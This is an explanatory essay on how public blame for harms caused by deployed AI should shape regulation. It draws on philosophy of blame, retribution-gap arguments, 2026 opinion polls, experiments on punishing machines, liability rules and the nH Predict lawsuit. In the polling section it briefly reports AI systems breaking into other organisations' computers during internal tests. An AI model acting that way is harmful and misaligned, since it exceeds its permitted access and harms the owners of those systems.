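# Public Blame for AI Harms and the Regulation of Deployed AI

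## What it means to blame an AI system, and how blame reaches regulators

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help doctors decide which patient to see first and judges decide whom to release on bail. Some of those decisions harm people. The victims, and many who only read about the case, then look for someone to blame. Legislators, agencies and courts have to decide how much weight to give these reactions when they write and apply rules for AI.

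Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to rank waiting patients by urgency. A woman arrives with pain in her jaw and back. The system ranks her as non-critical, and she dies of a heart attack before anyone examines her. Her family could blame the system, its developer (the company that trained it on old patient records and sold it), or its deployer (the organisation that put it to use). Here the deployer is the hospital, which had told its nurses to follow the ranking. The family could also blame all three at once.

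### Blame, accountability and liability

To blame someone or something is to hold them at fault for a past wrong. Accountability is the duty to answer for a harm and face consequences for it, and liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm or otherwise remedy it. The three often fall on the same party but can fall on different ones. The dead woman's family may blame the software, which cannot appear before an inquiry. The hospital's director may have to explain the death to a health authority despite never having heard of the ranking system. In many legal systems, the hospital must pay for the carelessness of a nurse it employs even if its managers did everything right.

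Blame still affects who is held accountable. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, a set of experiments on how people react when algorithms do harm, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) argue that deciding who is to blame helps identify candidates for accountability. They also report a worry that if an AI system receives blame that people deserved, those people may escape the duty to answer for what they did.

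Blame concerns what somebody has already done or failed to do. Forward-looking responsibility, as Lima and colleagues describe it, is an obligation concerning future actions, such as monitoring the triage system or having a nurse check every patient it ranks as non-critical. Somebody who neglects such an obligation can later be blamed for it. If the hospital had undertaken to audit the rankings every month and then skipped the audits, the family's case against it would be much stronger. Yet people do not always assign the two kinds of responsibility together. In an earlier study of bail decisions, which Lima and colleagues summarise, participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree but did not give the AI the same obligations for the future.

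Regulators can respond to past harm by ordering compensation for the family, and they can try to prevent future harm by setting a standard for hospital software. The family may be right to be angry about how this hospital behaved, but their anger could still be a poor guide to how emergency departments should use such software in the future.

### Three accounts of blame

Philosophers disagree about what blaming consists of. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave one of the most influential accounts in his essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He started from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it hurts as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you don't resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment, indignation, gratitude and similar emotional responses "reactive attitudes". They respond to the good or ill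 will behind an act, and they treat their target as someone capable of bearing responsibility.

These attitudes can lapse for two reasons. A person may have an excuse. A nurse who never saw the patient's name because the screen had frozen showed no ill will or indifference. Or the target may be exempt because, like a small child, it lacks the capacities that make such demands sensible. Strawson thought people take the "objective attitude" towards the exempt, seeing them as something to understand, manage, treat or train. He wrote of a person seen this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". This attitude can include fear and pity, but not resentment.

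Engineers who examine the triage system after the death, look for the error and then repair or scrap the software are taking the objective attitude to it. A daughter who hates the system for her mother's death is not, and philosophers disagree about whether she is making a mistake. Her reaction is plausible, because people get angry at much simpler machines. The philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams, in the Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine*, describes fury at a supermarket checkout that keeps locking up and resentment of an app that sends too many notifications. Williams suggests that such feelings may be directed at the machine, the people who designed it or some mixture. The answer seems to vary with the technology. The checkout reflects a company's wish to prevent theft, whereas a chatbot's output does not follow directly from what its makers put in. An official who hears that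 the public is angry "at the AI" may therefore still not know whether people blame the system, its makers or both.

Two other accounts put less weight on emotion. For T. M. Scanlon, as Lima and colleagues summarise him, to judge someone blameworthy is to compare their attitudes with what others may expect of them, and to blame them is to change one's relationship with them accordingly. The family might never shout at anyone and still blame the hospital in Scanlon's sense, by ceasing to trust it and taking their children elsewhere. David Shoemaker defines blame by its function, which is to signal the blamer's commitment to certain norms, whatever form the blame takes. A neighbour who shares the news story with an angry comment is telling everyone that a hospital must not leave the care of sick people to a ranking.

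These accounts differ on whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Strawson's reactive attitudes respond to the quality of someone's will, so they look misdirected if the triage system has none. If blame instead signals commitment to a norm, that signal can reach other people whether or not the system has a will. The experiments discussed in later sections seldom separate these meanings. Lima and colleagues use "reactive attitudes" to mean just judgments of blame, and they deliberately let participants decide what "blame" meant. This was a reasonable way to capture ordinary opinion, but a high score in such a study may reflect resentment, lost trust or a wish to take a public stand.

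### The responsibility gap, and the habit of treating software as a person

People are usually considered responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make this condition hard to meet. The triage system formed its own pattern from thousands of records instead of following a developer's rule that jaw pain can wait, and it may keep changing after the sale. The developer therefore cannot predict how it will rank a particular patient, and the hospital knows even less about how it works. If the software cannot be responsible either, the result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible for the patient's death.

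The argument concerns moral responsibility, but a legislature can still make the developer or the hospital pay for such deaths regardless of fault, as it may already do for defective products. A statute cannot make the payer blameworthy, however, and the family may want more than money. The size of the gap in practice also depends on the case. In this one, somebody at the hospital chose to have nurses follow the ranking that killed the patient, although nobody chose the ranking itself.

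Talk about AI often hides such choices. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities such as intention, feeling or understanding to something that is not human. "The AI decided that she could wait" is a mild case, because it puts software where one would expect a doctor. Lima and colleagues note that science fiction's portrayals of intelligent, sentient robots that act on purpose could leave people with false impressions that have moral and legal consequences. If the public comes to see the triage system as a careless member of staff, people may direct their anger at the software, and the hospital may never have to explain why no nurse checked again. But people may also be able to be angry at a machine and its owner at the same time. Whether treating AI systems as people distorts who is held to account is therefore partly a question of fact, and most disputes about public blame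 and AI depend on the answer.

### From public anger to a rule

In a democracy, public reactions reach those who govern AI by several routes, and each route changes them on the way.

Blame reaches regulators most slowly through elections and legislatures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, described AI data centres as prominent in major races before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In October a small group in favour of restrictions held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a city council hearing on AI safety. But people who vote for a candidate are also voting on everything else the candidate stands for, and a dispute over where to put a data centre has little to do with a death in a waiting room. Voters also had no obvious party to turn to. *Most adults think AI is developing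 too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a public opinion research centre, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

Agencies can move faster. A health or transport regulator hears from the public through complaints, press coverage, comments on draft rules and letters from worried legislators. It can use only the powers a statute gives it, but those may include ordering a product off the market within days. A single shocking event is therefore likely to have its quickest effect through agencies.

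Juries offer a more direct channel, at least in the United States, where ordinary citizens decide many civil cases. If the family sues, jurors may have to decide whether the hospital or the developer was careless and how much each must pay. In some cases they can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Indignation can therefore cost a hospital or developer money without any new law, and a large verdict gets the attention of other hospitals that use the product and of their insurers.

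Finally, customers can refuse to use an AI system, and their refusal can decide what gets built even if no official acts. Patients may avoid a hospital that sorts them by software, and hospitals may cancel their software contracts. Lima and colleagues cite genetically modified crops as a precedent, since public perceptions of risk shaped how those crops were received.

These routes lead to specific decisions. Someone must decide whether liability for the system's errors falls on the developer, the hospital or both in some proportion, and how safe the system must be. Suppose that nurses working alone fatally misjudge five patients in every ten thousand and the system three. The system is safer, but some patients will still die whom a nurse would have saved. The regulator must also decide whether to suspend the system after a death while investigators find the cause. The family may see suspension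 as the least the authorities can do, but on these invented figures more of the hospital's patients would die while the system was off.

### What the 2026 polls show

Americans are mostly uneasy about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data, using only those that recruited respondents at random. More people were negative than positive in every survey, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. When Pew first asked, in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

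Polls from the autumn of 2026 show what the unease is about:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Should keeping AI under human control be a government priority? | About 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
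| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Must AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down? | 86% in favour, 9% against |

The Quinnipiac figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the public preferred slowing development to stopping it. Before that autumn, in a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% already said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

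None of this measures blame for a harm. People can worry about what may happen without having a culprit in mind, but to blame someone they need an event, a target and some view of how the target behaved. Someone who fears human extinction may think an overstretched hospital was at fault for the triage death, and an AI enthusiast may be furious with the developer. A legislator can reasonably read the 86% as support for safety standards, which aim to prevent future harm, but the figure doesn't help a court divide damages between developer and hospital.

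Some poll questions come closer to measuring blame. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News (2026) had asked in May what AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for, and 78% said to give themselves more power, while 71% said to make scientific and medical advances. These opinions about character and motive probably make people more likely to blame a company once something goes wrong, but they do not show whom people would blame for a given accident.

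After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests, the polling company YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% government, and 7% the company whose computers the AI had entered. Another 14% did not know. These answers cover practically everyone, so either YouGov did not offer the AI system itself as an answer or almost nobody chose it. YouGov also combined developer and deployer in one answer, so respondents could not choose between them, which is the choice the triage case presents. And YouGov draws its respondents from a panel that anyone can join, a method Roser distrusts, so he leaves such polls out of his comparison. Still, the result suggests that most people name a company when they must hold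 one party most responsible for a specific incident. In the same poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage that their AI systems cause.

### The problem, and five answers to it

Lima and colleagues want to know how the public will react because they foresee conflicts between the design of AI systems, their regulation and public opinion. People vandalised self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian, yet other research suggests that people react too mildly when an algorithm discriminates. In either case, the rules that would make a system safe to use may differ from the rules that the public would accept as just. The regulator with the triage system faces a small version of this problem, since a death has outraged a city but the figures support leaving the software switched on.

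There are five main views on how to respond to public blame for AI harms. The first is that the law should move closer to what the public thinks wrongdoers deserve, because people lose faith in a legal system that doesn't respond to what they see as a wrong. A more guarded view treats public blame as evidence, which officials should check for error and bias before they act on it. On a third view, regulators should compare deaths and injuries with and without the system and decide on that basis alone, however angry people are. A fourth is that only people and companies should ever have to answer for what an AI system does. Finally, some philosophers defend blaming the AI systems themselves, arguing that blame can be socially useful even when its target has no mind.

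## The case for bringing the law closer to what the public thinks is deserved

When an AI system harms someone, supporters of this view want the law to hold responsible roughly those whom most people would hold responsible, and to treat them about as severely as most people would. They think legislators writing rules for AI should start from ordinary judgments of desert (what someone deserves for what they did) and depart from them only for a strong reason. They do not want the public to decide individual cases. Suppose most people think the hospital in the triage case deserves a heavy penalty for telling its nurses to follow the ranking. Supporters would then consider a statute that set a small fine defective, even if that fine were enough to make other hospitals careful.

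### A say for the people at risk

One argument for the view is democratic:

1. People who bear the risks of a technology should have a say in the rules that govern it.
2. AI systems impose risks on people who neither bought them nor agreed to their use, such as patients, defendants and pedestrians.
3. Rules about who answers for a harm involve trade-offs, for instance between compensating victims and encouraging innovation, which experts cannot settle by expertise alone.
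4. The public should therefore have a say in who answers for the harm that AI systems do.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park, 2021) takes much of this reasoning from Henrik Skaug Sætra, who treats responsibility for machines as a political question. It also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who defined the public as everyone indirectly affected by what others do. The woman who died in the waiting room belonged to that public, as she had no part in the contract between the hospital and the developer.

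The premises are hard to reject, but supporters need a further argument to show that the law should follow people's views about what is deserved in particular. A voter can want the hospital's managers punished and also want independent safety standards, which most people in the Quinnipiac poll favoured. Legislators who passed the standards but left the managers alone would still have listened to that voter.

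### The utility of desert

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley made a practical argument for matching punishment to what the public thinks is deserved, which they called the utility of desert. Robinson also calls it "empirical desert", and *140 Characters of Justice?* (Ravid and Dror, 2023) traces the debate about it. The argument has three premises. First, people in a community largely agree on which acts deserve punishment and how much, and researchers can discover these judgments with surveys and experiments. Second, a legal system gains moral credibility when its courts punish in line with those judgments. Third, people are more willing to obey and help a legal system they find morally credible, whereas people who lose faith in the courts may take justice into their own hands. Robinson concludes that a state that wants less crime should punish according to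 the community's idea of desert.

This argument appeals to consequences to defend punishing people as they deserve, a practice usually defended on other grounds. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing simply because they deserve it, and Kant would have punished them even if it did society no good. Robinson needs to show only that people hold intuitions about desert and react badly when the courts ignore them, not that those intuitions are true. He also points out that the law already defers to such intuitions. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, excuses people who acted under duress or while insane, although a legislature that cared only about deterrence would have reason to refuse such excuses.

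Robinson's theory concerns criminal law and has to be stretched somewhat to apply to AI, where the cooperation of nurses, patients and software companies would matter as well as that of potential criminals. Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park cite a milder warning from Bartosz Brożek and Bartosz Janik that if legal responsibility drifts too far from the ordinary idea of it, the rules become unfamiliar to the people they are supposed to guide and turn into "law in the books" instead of "law in action". For example, a statute might require every hospital to register an official who answers for its software. If neither the staff nor the official thinks the post carries any real blame, the hospital will register someone and carry on as before.

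The argument is weakest in moving from the law's credibility to people's obedience. Ravid and Dror analysed thousands of Twitter posts about verdicts and sentences in four well-known American criminal cases, and found signs that satisfaction with an outcome was associated with trust in the legal system. But what people say about the courts after a verdict may not reflect whether they obey the law. Posts about murder trials also don't show how people would treat a hospital's triage software after a court cleared its developer.

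### Danaher's retribution gap

AI might make the mismatch between law and intuition much worse. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that machines with a high degree of autonomy will leave people wanting to punish when nobody deserves punishment. His argument runs as follows:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to punish that agent or someone responsible for it, and many moral and legal philosophers think they are right to.
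2. As robots do more, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. People will therefore look to punish robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. Neither the robots nor the people behind them will be appropriate targets.
5. If people look for an appropriate target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore open a retribution gap.

Danaher supports the first premise with psychology. People readily see events as somebody's doing, and in experiments they spend their own money to punish those who break a group's norms. They also tend to punish according to what they think offenders deserve, even when they say they favour deterrence. For the fourth premise, Danaher argues that robots probably lack the beliefs and intentions that culpability requires, and that their makers may not be culpable either. Danaher thinks retributive punishment fits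 only those who intended a harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, and a programmer may have done none of these if the machine learned its harmful behaviour after release. Large teams build such systems, so each person bears only a small share of any blame that remains.

As with Matthias's responsibility gap, the law could still get victims paid, and Danaher suggests a public insurance fund as one way to do it. The wish to punish is harder to satisfy. Danaher argues that people who blamed the robot itself would only be tricking themselves into thinking they had found a culprit, and that manufacturers would have a reason to build machines that attract blame. Another proposal borrows from military law and would hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as commanders are for their troops. Danaher grants that this might work. But he recalls General Yamashita, whom the Americans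 executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines although he had allegedly not known of them, and he worries that such a strict rule could keep safer machines off the market.

Danaher fears that the retribution gap will lead people to find scapegoats and, citing Robinson, to lose respect for the law. He also sees it as an opportunity for reformers who want to replace retribution. He does not oppose autonomous robots or insist that someone must fill the gap.

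His fourth premise is the doubtful one. He allows for exceptions to it, and the triage case may be one. If the hospital's managers had ignored earlier warnings about the ranking, a court could reasonably call them reckless. There would be a retribution gap only if everyone had taken proper care and the patient still died.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) accepts that people have retributive impulses but denies that these justify punishment. On the evolutionary account he adopts, anger at wrongdoers spread because it had useful effects, such as discouraging others from doing wrong. The anger also makes punishment feel right regardless of its effects, but if that feeling evolved because it was useful, it is no evidence that punishment has any value apart from its effects. There may not even be a retribution gap, because if nobody deserves punishment for the patient's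 death, nobody who deserves it has escaped, as Danaher himself concedes. People would still have an unsatisfied wish to punish, which Kraaijeveld thinks they have a duty to control. He suggests a technique from research on unconscious bias, in which people rehearse a plan such as "if I hear of a robot harming someone and can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is the wrong response".

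Kraaijeveld illustrates the danger with the vandalism that followed the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber car struck in Arizona in 2018. People attacked vans near Phoenix that belonged to a different company, Waymo, and had a different make and different drivers. He admits that nobody can be sure the attackers wanted retribution.

His argument works against anyone who takes public anger as proof of guilt. It is much weaker against Robinson, whose case requires only that people have these intuitions and act on them. A reply to Robinson would have to show that the intuitions can change or that ignoring them does little damage. Rehearsing a plan may help someone who already wants to be less vengeful, but a grieving family is unlikely to try it.

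### Wishes that conflict with one another

Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park tested whether people want to punish machines. They recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant considered a harmful act in medicine or war. The wrongdoer was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either autonomously or under human supervision.

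Participants who had drawn a machine first gave their views on punishing machines in general, and on whether machines should have two things that punishment presupposes. A machine without assets cannot pay damages, and it is hard to imagine criminal punishment for one with no physical independence. Participants then read the case and judged the wrongdoer. The average answers were:

| Judgment | AI programs and robots | Humans |
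|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the harm (0 to 3) | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment (0 to 3) | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act (0 to 3) | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Punishment would achieve retribution (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | – |
| Punishment would deter (−2 to 2) | −0.75 | – |
| Punishment would reform (−2 to 2) | 0.55 | – |
| Willingness to grant assets (−2 to 2) | −0.96 | – |
| Willingness to grant physical independence (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | – |

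On average, people wanted some punishment for machines that they thought were barely aware of what they had done. They wanted it even though they doubted that it would deter the machine or achieve retribution, and even though they were unwilling to grant the machine what would make it punishable. This is more striking because they were asked about the effects of punishment first, and someone who has just said that punishing a machine is pointless has a reason to stay consistent by not asking for it.

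Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Punishment scores for machines had a standard deviation of 1.28 on a scale three points wide, and a sizeable number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine. Those who expected punishment to deter wanted more of it (correlation 0.34), as did those who expected retribution (0.28). So part of the conflict is between different people rather than within individuals, though Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park report that most participants wanted to punish the machine regardless.

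Legislators have no obvious way to write the participants' wish to punish machines into law. They could make machines punishable through electronic personhood, a proposed legal status that would let an AI system hold duties and assets, but the participants did not want machines to hold assets. They could interpret "punishment" as repair, since participants did think that machines could learn from their wrongs. But belief in reform had no correlation with wanting punishment (−0.02), so reform doesn't seem to be what participants wanted. Or legislators could explain that punishing software achieves nothing and hope that the wish fades. Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park think this might work, but they did not test it.

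A more promising route is to punish the people and companies involved with the machine. Participants also judged that manufacturers, supervisors and others who might be liable under existing law were all responsible and deserved punishment. When the machine acted under supervision, they judged its supervisor more harshly. Legislators could therefore act on much of what the public wants without punishing the machine. Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park leave open whether people would then stop wanting to punish it.

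### The satisfaction gap

Compensation alone may not satisfy victims. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, asks readers to imagine a society in which a generous fund pays accident victims quickly and in full. A driver who knocks someone down can then walk away and never think of the victim again. Many people would still feel that something was missing. Mulligan calls it satisfaction, the restoration of the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. She doubts that victims can get it from whichever target is legally convenient. If a gardening robot learns from some unusual experience to smash windows, its owner may not care that a distant manufacturer has to pay. Mulligan concludes that we should punish robots if doing so helps the people they hurt.

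Her own evidence makes that "if" doubtful. She cites research in which revenge satisfied people when the wrongdoer understood that the suffering was a response to the earlier wrong. A triage program cannot understand this. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports experiments on whether punishing machines restores a sense of justice. In a pilot study, people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In the first main study, people who punished a machine felt that less justice had been restored than people who punished a human did. Two further studies reproduced only some of these findings. In a fourth, Eng and Yam tested two possible explanations, that punishment may be a message to the wrongdoer, which a machine cannot take in, or that it may be retribution, which requires a target that can suffer. They conclude that punishing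 machines does not restore a sense of justice as consistently as punishing humans does. Because the replications were mixed, it is uncertain how large or general the difference is.

If Mulligan is right about substitutes and Eng and Yam are right about machines, victims could be dissatisfied whoever or whatever the law punishes. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) calls the difference between the punishment people expect after an AI harm and what the legal system delivers a "satisfaction gap". Unlike Danaher's gap, it can arise even when someone deserves punishment. A court could imprison a guilty hospital director, and the patient's family might still feel cheated because the program that harmed the patient remained in use. Deleting the program might not help either, since people may not regard deletion as a harm to it.

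Ungless and colleagues also suspect that people's considered opinions differ from how they act in the moment. In an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, participants gave up some of their own reward to deny money to a computer that had split it unfairly, and later acknowledged that money meant nothing to the computer. A questionnaire might therefore understate how vengeful people are when a machine harms them. Nobody has measured the satisfaction gap, though Ungless and colleagues propose a research programme to do so. They also accept that the law can work without full public support.

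Punishment is also only one source of satisfaction. Mulligan notes that many people who sue say they wanted an apology, and that victims who participate actively in their case and tell their story in court tend to feel better about the outcome, even though they often receive less money. A public hearing where the director had to explain why no nurse checked again might help the dead woman's family more than anything done to the software.

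### Prejudiced, changeable and hard to measure

Critics of empirical desert reply that the public's sense of justice can be prejudiced or too harsh. In the posts that Ravid and Dror analysed, calls for retribution often came with racist and misogynist remarks. American politicians from the 1970s onwards won votes with "tough on crime" laws, including long mandatory sentences, and many scholars blame this deference to public opinion for mass imprisonment. Robinson answers that the politicians misread the public. When researchers give people the details of a case and ask for a sentence, the answers follow the seriousness of the wrong and are often much milder than the sentence the statute sets. This is a good reply about sentencing in general, but it does not address prejudice against particular defendants. If people judge a foreign software company more harshly than a local hospital for the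 same carelessness, a law that followed their judgments would have the same bias.

Other critics doubt that intuitions are stable enough to base the law on. Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argue that judgments about punishment depend on culture and can change with it. Reactions to machines seem particularly easy to change. Danaher describes experiments in which people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing or if it looked less human. A manufacturer could change either feature in the next model without making it safer. Supporters could limit themselves to general principles, such as that carelessness deserves more than bad luck and that penalties should match the wrong, and not rely on judgments about particular machines. This is sensible, but legislators could rarely use such broad principles to decide how to divide responsibility between a developer and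 a hospital.

Public opinion about what is deserved is also hard to measure. Ravid and Dror found that Twitter users mostly argued about whether defendants were guilty and said little about what they deserved, and it was unclear whose voices the platform amplified. Surveys avoid some of these problems, but their results depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov made people name the party most responsible for an AI break-in, most named a company. When Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park let participants judge each party separately, participants assigned responsibility to all of them, including the machine. A legislator who saw only one of these results would be misled about what the public wants. Some supporters would therefore give more weight to opinions formed after deliberation.

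### Joint and several liability as a compromise

Lima, Cha, Jeon and Park found that their participants blamed everyone involved, and suggest that the law could share liability among all those parties, starting from the existing rule of joint and several liability. This rule lets a victim collect all the damages from any one of the parties at fault. Under the alternative, proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share.

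Suppose a jury values the family's loss at $100,000 and finds the developer 80% at fault and the hospital 20%. The developer has gone bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the family gets only the hospital's $20,000 share. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $100,000 from the hospital, which then has to try to recover $80,000 from the bankrupt developer.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends joint and several liability for harms involving generative AI, but only among companies and users who failed to take reasonable care. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. When told that software cannot legally be at fault, these jurors often moved part of its share to the victim or the user rather than to the company that had deployed it. Joint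 and several liability protects a victim when the blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. If the jury gives the dead woman 10% of the fault for not describing her pain clearly, a court that deducts her share will award $90,000, and the rule cannot restore the other $10,000.

Laws differ on how companies share liability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software released from 9 December 2026, makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions divides liability in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

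The compromise gets victims paid and holds every careless party liable, which fits how widely people spread responsibility. But Robinson's evidence indicates that people want consequences in proportion to blame, so they may think it unjust for a hospital that was 20% at fault to pay everything. Supporters can answer that the $100,000 is compensation, not punishment, and that a court can still fine each party according to its fault.

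## The case for examining public blame before acting on it

A legislator who follows public judgments about what people deserve inherits the public's prejudices and has to choose between conflicting surveys. Supporters of the more guarded view, which treats public blame as evidence, propose two ways of examining it. The first is diagnosis, in which an investigator reads people's complaints for clues about what went wrong. The second is deliberation, in which a policymaker finds out which public attitudes survive informed discussion and ethical criticism. After the death in the triage case, diagnosis might help explain why no nurse looked at the woman again, and deliberation might help settle how far a hospital should answer for following such a ranking.

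### Reading blame as data about failure

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal PNAS, make the case for diagnosis. They accept that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and that making a scapegoat of the software can protect the people who built and used it. But they think that people who blame an AI system usually do so because something has violated their expectations, and that their complaints can help to show what. They compare blame to telemetry, the stream of readings that engineers collect from a machine while it runs. They sort it into three kinds:

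| Kind of blame | Typical complaints | Failure it suggests | Party it implicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works"; "the system just did it" | The system is opaque, or nobody explained it | Mainly the designer, sometimes the deployer |
| Diminished control | "I was ignored"; "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over decisions that people should make | Mainly the deployer |
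| Condemnation | "The AI is unethical"; "the system put lives at risk" | Someone has crossed a moral or safety boundary | Possibly the designer, the deployer and regulators together |

Killoran and Park connect these kinds to existing law, under which designers may face product liability claims and deployers may face negligence claims. The connection is loose. For example, if the developer of the triage system had written a clear guide to its rankings and the hospital had never given it to the nurses, the nurses' complaints would sound like ignorance even though the hospital was at fault.

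The scheme is most useful where different failures need different repairs. Suppose a nurse tells the inquiry that the woman looked ill but that staff were not allowed to move anyone up the list. A hospital that heard only "the AI got it wrong" might buy a more accurate system, or one that explains its rankings. Neither would help a nurse who has to follow the ranking. The nurse's complaint is about diminished control, so investigators should examine the hospital's instructions before the software.

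### The nH Predict lawsuit

Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth built the program, which compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after a hospital stay. This description comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

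The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors, knew that 90% of its denials were wrong, and counted on few people appealing.

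UnitedHealth Group disputes nearly all of this. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it did not cover the care Lokken received after the denial, but it denies any liability. A spokesperson for Optum, part of the group, told Becker's that the program is only a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan.

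No court has yet decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim threw out several claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the case now depends on whether they did. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The court let the company withhold the source code and did not yet decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

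The order also cites a finding by US Senate investigators that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding is stronger than an allegation, but it doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong or that the software caused them, since naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as the software. In September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence, and the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker listed no judgment as of mid-October.

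The complaints in this case can be sorted into Killoran and Park's three kinds, though they do not do so themselves. A family that never learned why payment ended on a particular day could complain of ignorance. A doctor who approved more care and saw the insurer refuse it could complain of diminished control, and so could naviHealth's own staff. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, it would matter less that a person signed every denial, because someone who faces punishment for disagreeing with a program is a poor check on it. The claim that UnitedHealth knowingly profited from patients' silence is condemnation, aimed at the company rather than the software.

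An investigator following the scheme would therefore examine staff incentives, which seems right. But the plaintiffs' lawyers reached the same subject without the scheme, by asking whether UnitedHealth had kept a contractual promise. The March order gives them records on how naviHealth assessed, paid and disciplined the coordinators who recommended care. The scheme also does less to separate the developer from the deployer here than it would in the triage case, since UnitedHealth owns both.

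### Can complaints reveal the cause?

Killoran and Park offer no evidence that the scheme works. They draw the three kinds of blame from earlier research, including Killoran's doctoral thesis, but do not report whether two people would sort the same complaints the same way. They also do not compare the kinds of blame that followed an accident with the cause that investigators later found. They describe linking blame to legal outcomes as "an emerging research agenda". A simple test would be to collect public comments on, say, fifty AI accidents with known causes, have several people classify the comments without knowing those causes, and see how often the most common kind of blame pointed to the right failure.

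Sorting complaints could be difficult because people complain about several things at once. "It put her life at risk and nobody could stop it" fits both condemnation and diminished control, and the investigator would have to decide which part mattered. Most people also have no inside knowledge. A nurse who says she could not override the ranking is a witness, but a stranger who makes the same claim online may be repeating a headline.

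Some experimental evidence counts against a simple reading of the ignorance category. Lima and colleagues gave some of their participants a simple explanation of why an AI system had made a harmful decision. The explanation did not change how much they blamed the system, its developers or its users, although it should have reduced their blame if they had blamed the system because they did not understand it. When the explanation showed that the system had discriminated by race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, so an explanation can evidently give people grounds for condemnation. These were short written cases, however, and a patient's family might respond differently to a full account from a doctor.

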